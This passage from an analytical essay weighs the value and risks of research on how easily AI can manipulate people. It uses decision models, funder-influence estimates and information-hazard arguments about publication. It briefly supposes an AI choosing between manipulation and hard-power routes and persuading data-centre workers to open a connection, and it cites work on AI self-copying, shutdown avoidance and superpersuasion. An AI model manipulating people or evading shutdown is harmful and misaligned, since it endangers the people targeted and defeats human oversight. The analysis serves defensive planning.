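The planners don't have to accept the average to see that the answer is valuable. Whichever state is true, exactly one of them is funding the wrong programme, so a perfect study would make one of them switch and gain 1 point. Both can agree on this, since each is 95% sure that the other will be the one to switch. (This assumes that a second copy of a programme achieves as much as the first. If it achieves less, the planners gain less from the answer, because between them they are already covering both threats.)

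This optimism about the other person holds generally. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove that when two people disagree about which of two states holds, each expects a study to move the other's belief towards their own, and a more informative study to move it further. With more than two states, the result needs extra conditions. A particular finding can still move their beliefs further apart.

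A fallible study may not change what either planner does. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time. The planner at 5% expects it to lower the other's belief from 95% to about 72% on average. But no single result can raise the first planner's belief above 32% or lower the second's below 68%, so neither switches and the test is worth nothing. It would have to be more than 95% accurate to change either planner's decision. If the two had pooled their money and agreed to act on a shared belief of 50%, the original test would be worth 0.4 points. Confident people have good reason to pay little for studies. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of measurements and decisions, a more precise starting belief makes every measurement less valuable.

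Real disagreements about AI can be even harder to resolve than this one. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown, but the participants' forecasts implied that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

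The most informative questions for the worried group were mainly about alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A study of manipulability could similarly answer one planner's question without changing another's view.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking planners beforehand what would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, interviews with 24 experts and forecasters produced questions about AI risk that were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. If planners who disagree about manipulability can name a result that would make any of them move money, an experiment that tests for it is likely to be worth more than a larger version of an existing experiment.

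### From a finding to a changed grant

A finding that should change a decision often doesn't change it. In Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders*, researchers have to find a funder, reach a conclusion that calls for a change, and persuade the funder to make it. The benefit then depends on how much money moves, how much more good it does in its new use, and how many years sooner the funder makes the change than it would have otherwise.

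In one example, a report has a 90% chance of justifying a change and the funder then has a 30% chance of acting, so the overall chance of a change is 27%. The funder spends $1 million a year, and the change would cut its cost of saving a year of healthy life from $1,000 to $100. The project costs about $115,000 and brings the change forward by one year, so it saves a year of healthy life for about $50, which is as good as some of the best charities. The result depends heavily on the funder starting with a poor use of money, and a planner already near the best split has much less to gain.

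The earlier estimate valued a 70% accurate test of manipulability at $340,000 for a planner dividing $100 million. That assumed the planner would always act on the result. If the chance of acting is 30%, the test is worth only about $102,000, too little to justify a $200,000 experiment. The experiment would roughly break even if its result also guided a second $100 million budget.

Rethink Priorities admits that many of the model's inputs are guesses and that funders' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done may not be reliable. The model also leaves out the cost of switching, such as replacing specialist staff.

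### When attackers read the finding

Information can't have negative value in any of the calculations so far, because only the planner learns the answer. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) considers how true information can help someone do harm. The information can be specific data, a general idea, or a discussion that draws attention to a weakness people already knew about. An adversary must search many possible attacks for a good one, so the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to the adversary. Military research carries a similar danger, since an enemy may copy new weapons until "we battle our own inventions".

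Persuasion researchers acknowledge that their work could be misused. *I understand your perspective* (2026) warns that developers could use its findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes how someone could combine a system like its own with personal profiles and repeated testing to find the arguments that work on each individual.

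A small harm of this kind would cancel the study's benefit for dividing effort. In the two-route model, perfect information lowered the average risk only from 4.46 points to 4.31. If publishing the study raised manipulation risk by more than about 7%, the planner would have been better off without the study. For the 70% accurate test, the limit is about 1%.

A number alone can also help an attacker choose a route. Suppose k is 3, the undefended risks are 15 points for manipulation and 10 for hard power, the planner has split the budget evenly, and an AI that doesn't know which route is easier picks one at random.

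| What happens | Risk |
|---|---|
| nobody learns how manipulable people are | 2.79 points |
| the AI and the planner learn, and the planner moves to the best split | 2.73 points |
| the AI and the planner learn, but the planner does nothing | 3.35 points |

If the planner moves to the best split, both routes become equally hard, so the AI gains nothing from knowing which used to be easier. If the planner doesn't act, publication only helps the AI. In this example, publishing is worthwhile only if the planner is more than 91% likely to act. If the AI would have known anyway, the risk starts at 3.35 points and publication can only lower it.

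### Would they learn it anyway?

Many researchers defend publication by arguing that people who want to manipulate others already know how, or soon will. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how online posts can influence the answers of AI search engines, argues that companies already sell this as a service and that defenders need the measurements more than attackers do. The paper withholds the tools that would make misuse easier. According to Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), sellers of other AI systems suggest that their products can detect a user's emotions and adjust how they persuade. Measurements are also widely available. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists success rates of 82% to 99% for six leading models in an experiment on reversing attitudes.

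Sellers' claims show that they want to manipulate people well, but not that they can. Even if the most capable developers can, others may learn from the finding. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. It also rejects the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do.

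The argument that large AI companies would discover the same facts on their own also weakens the case for the study. If they would, the people best placed to build defences would have those facts too, and publication would add little to either manipulation or defence.

It also matters what defenders can do with the knowledge. Software companies can often fix a published flaw within weeks. But when, in 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think weaknesses in social life are often hard to fix, as the locks were. For example, people recognise a colleague by voice, and it would be hard for them to stop. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

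Experiments could test both sides of this argument. Researchers could give moderately skilled developers a paper on manipulation, under controlled conditions, and measure whether they build a more manipulative system than a similar group without it. If they don't, the inevitability argument would look much stronger. A second experiment could test whether defenders with the paper build a better monitor or write a better warning. The short warning that halved an AI's effect on political views suggests some social weaknesses have simple remedies. It would also help to know whether manipulative products on the market improve after a method is published, or were already using it.

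To divide the effort, a planner needs to know that, say, 6 of 100 data-centre workers opened the connection. An attacker would learn far more from the messages that persuaded them than from that number. Researchers could therefore give planners the number privately and show the messages only to people building defences. Publishing even the number alone could draw attention to the workers as a target, so the planner should strengthen the defences first.
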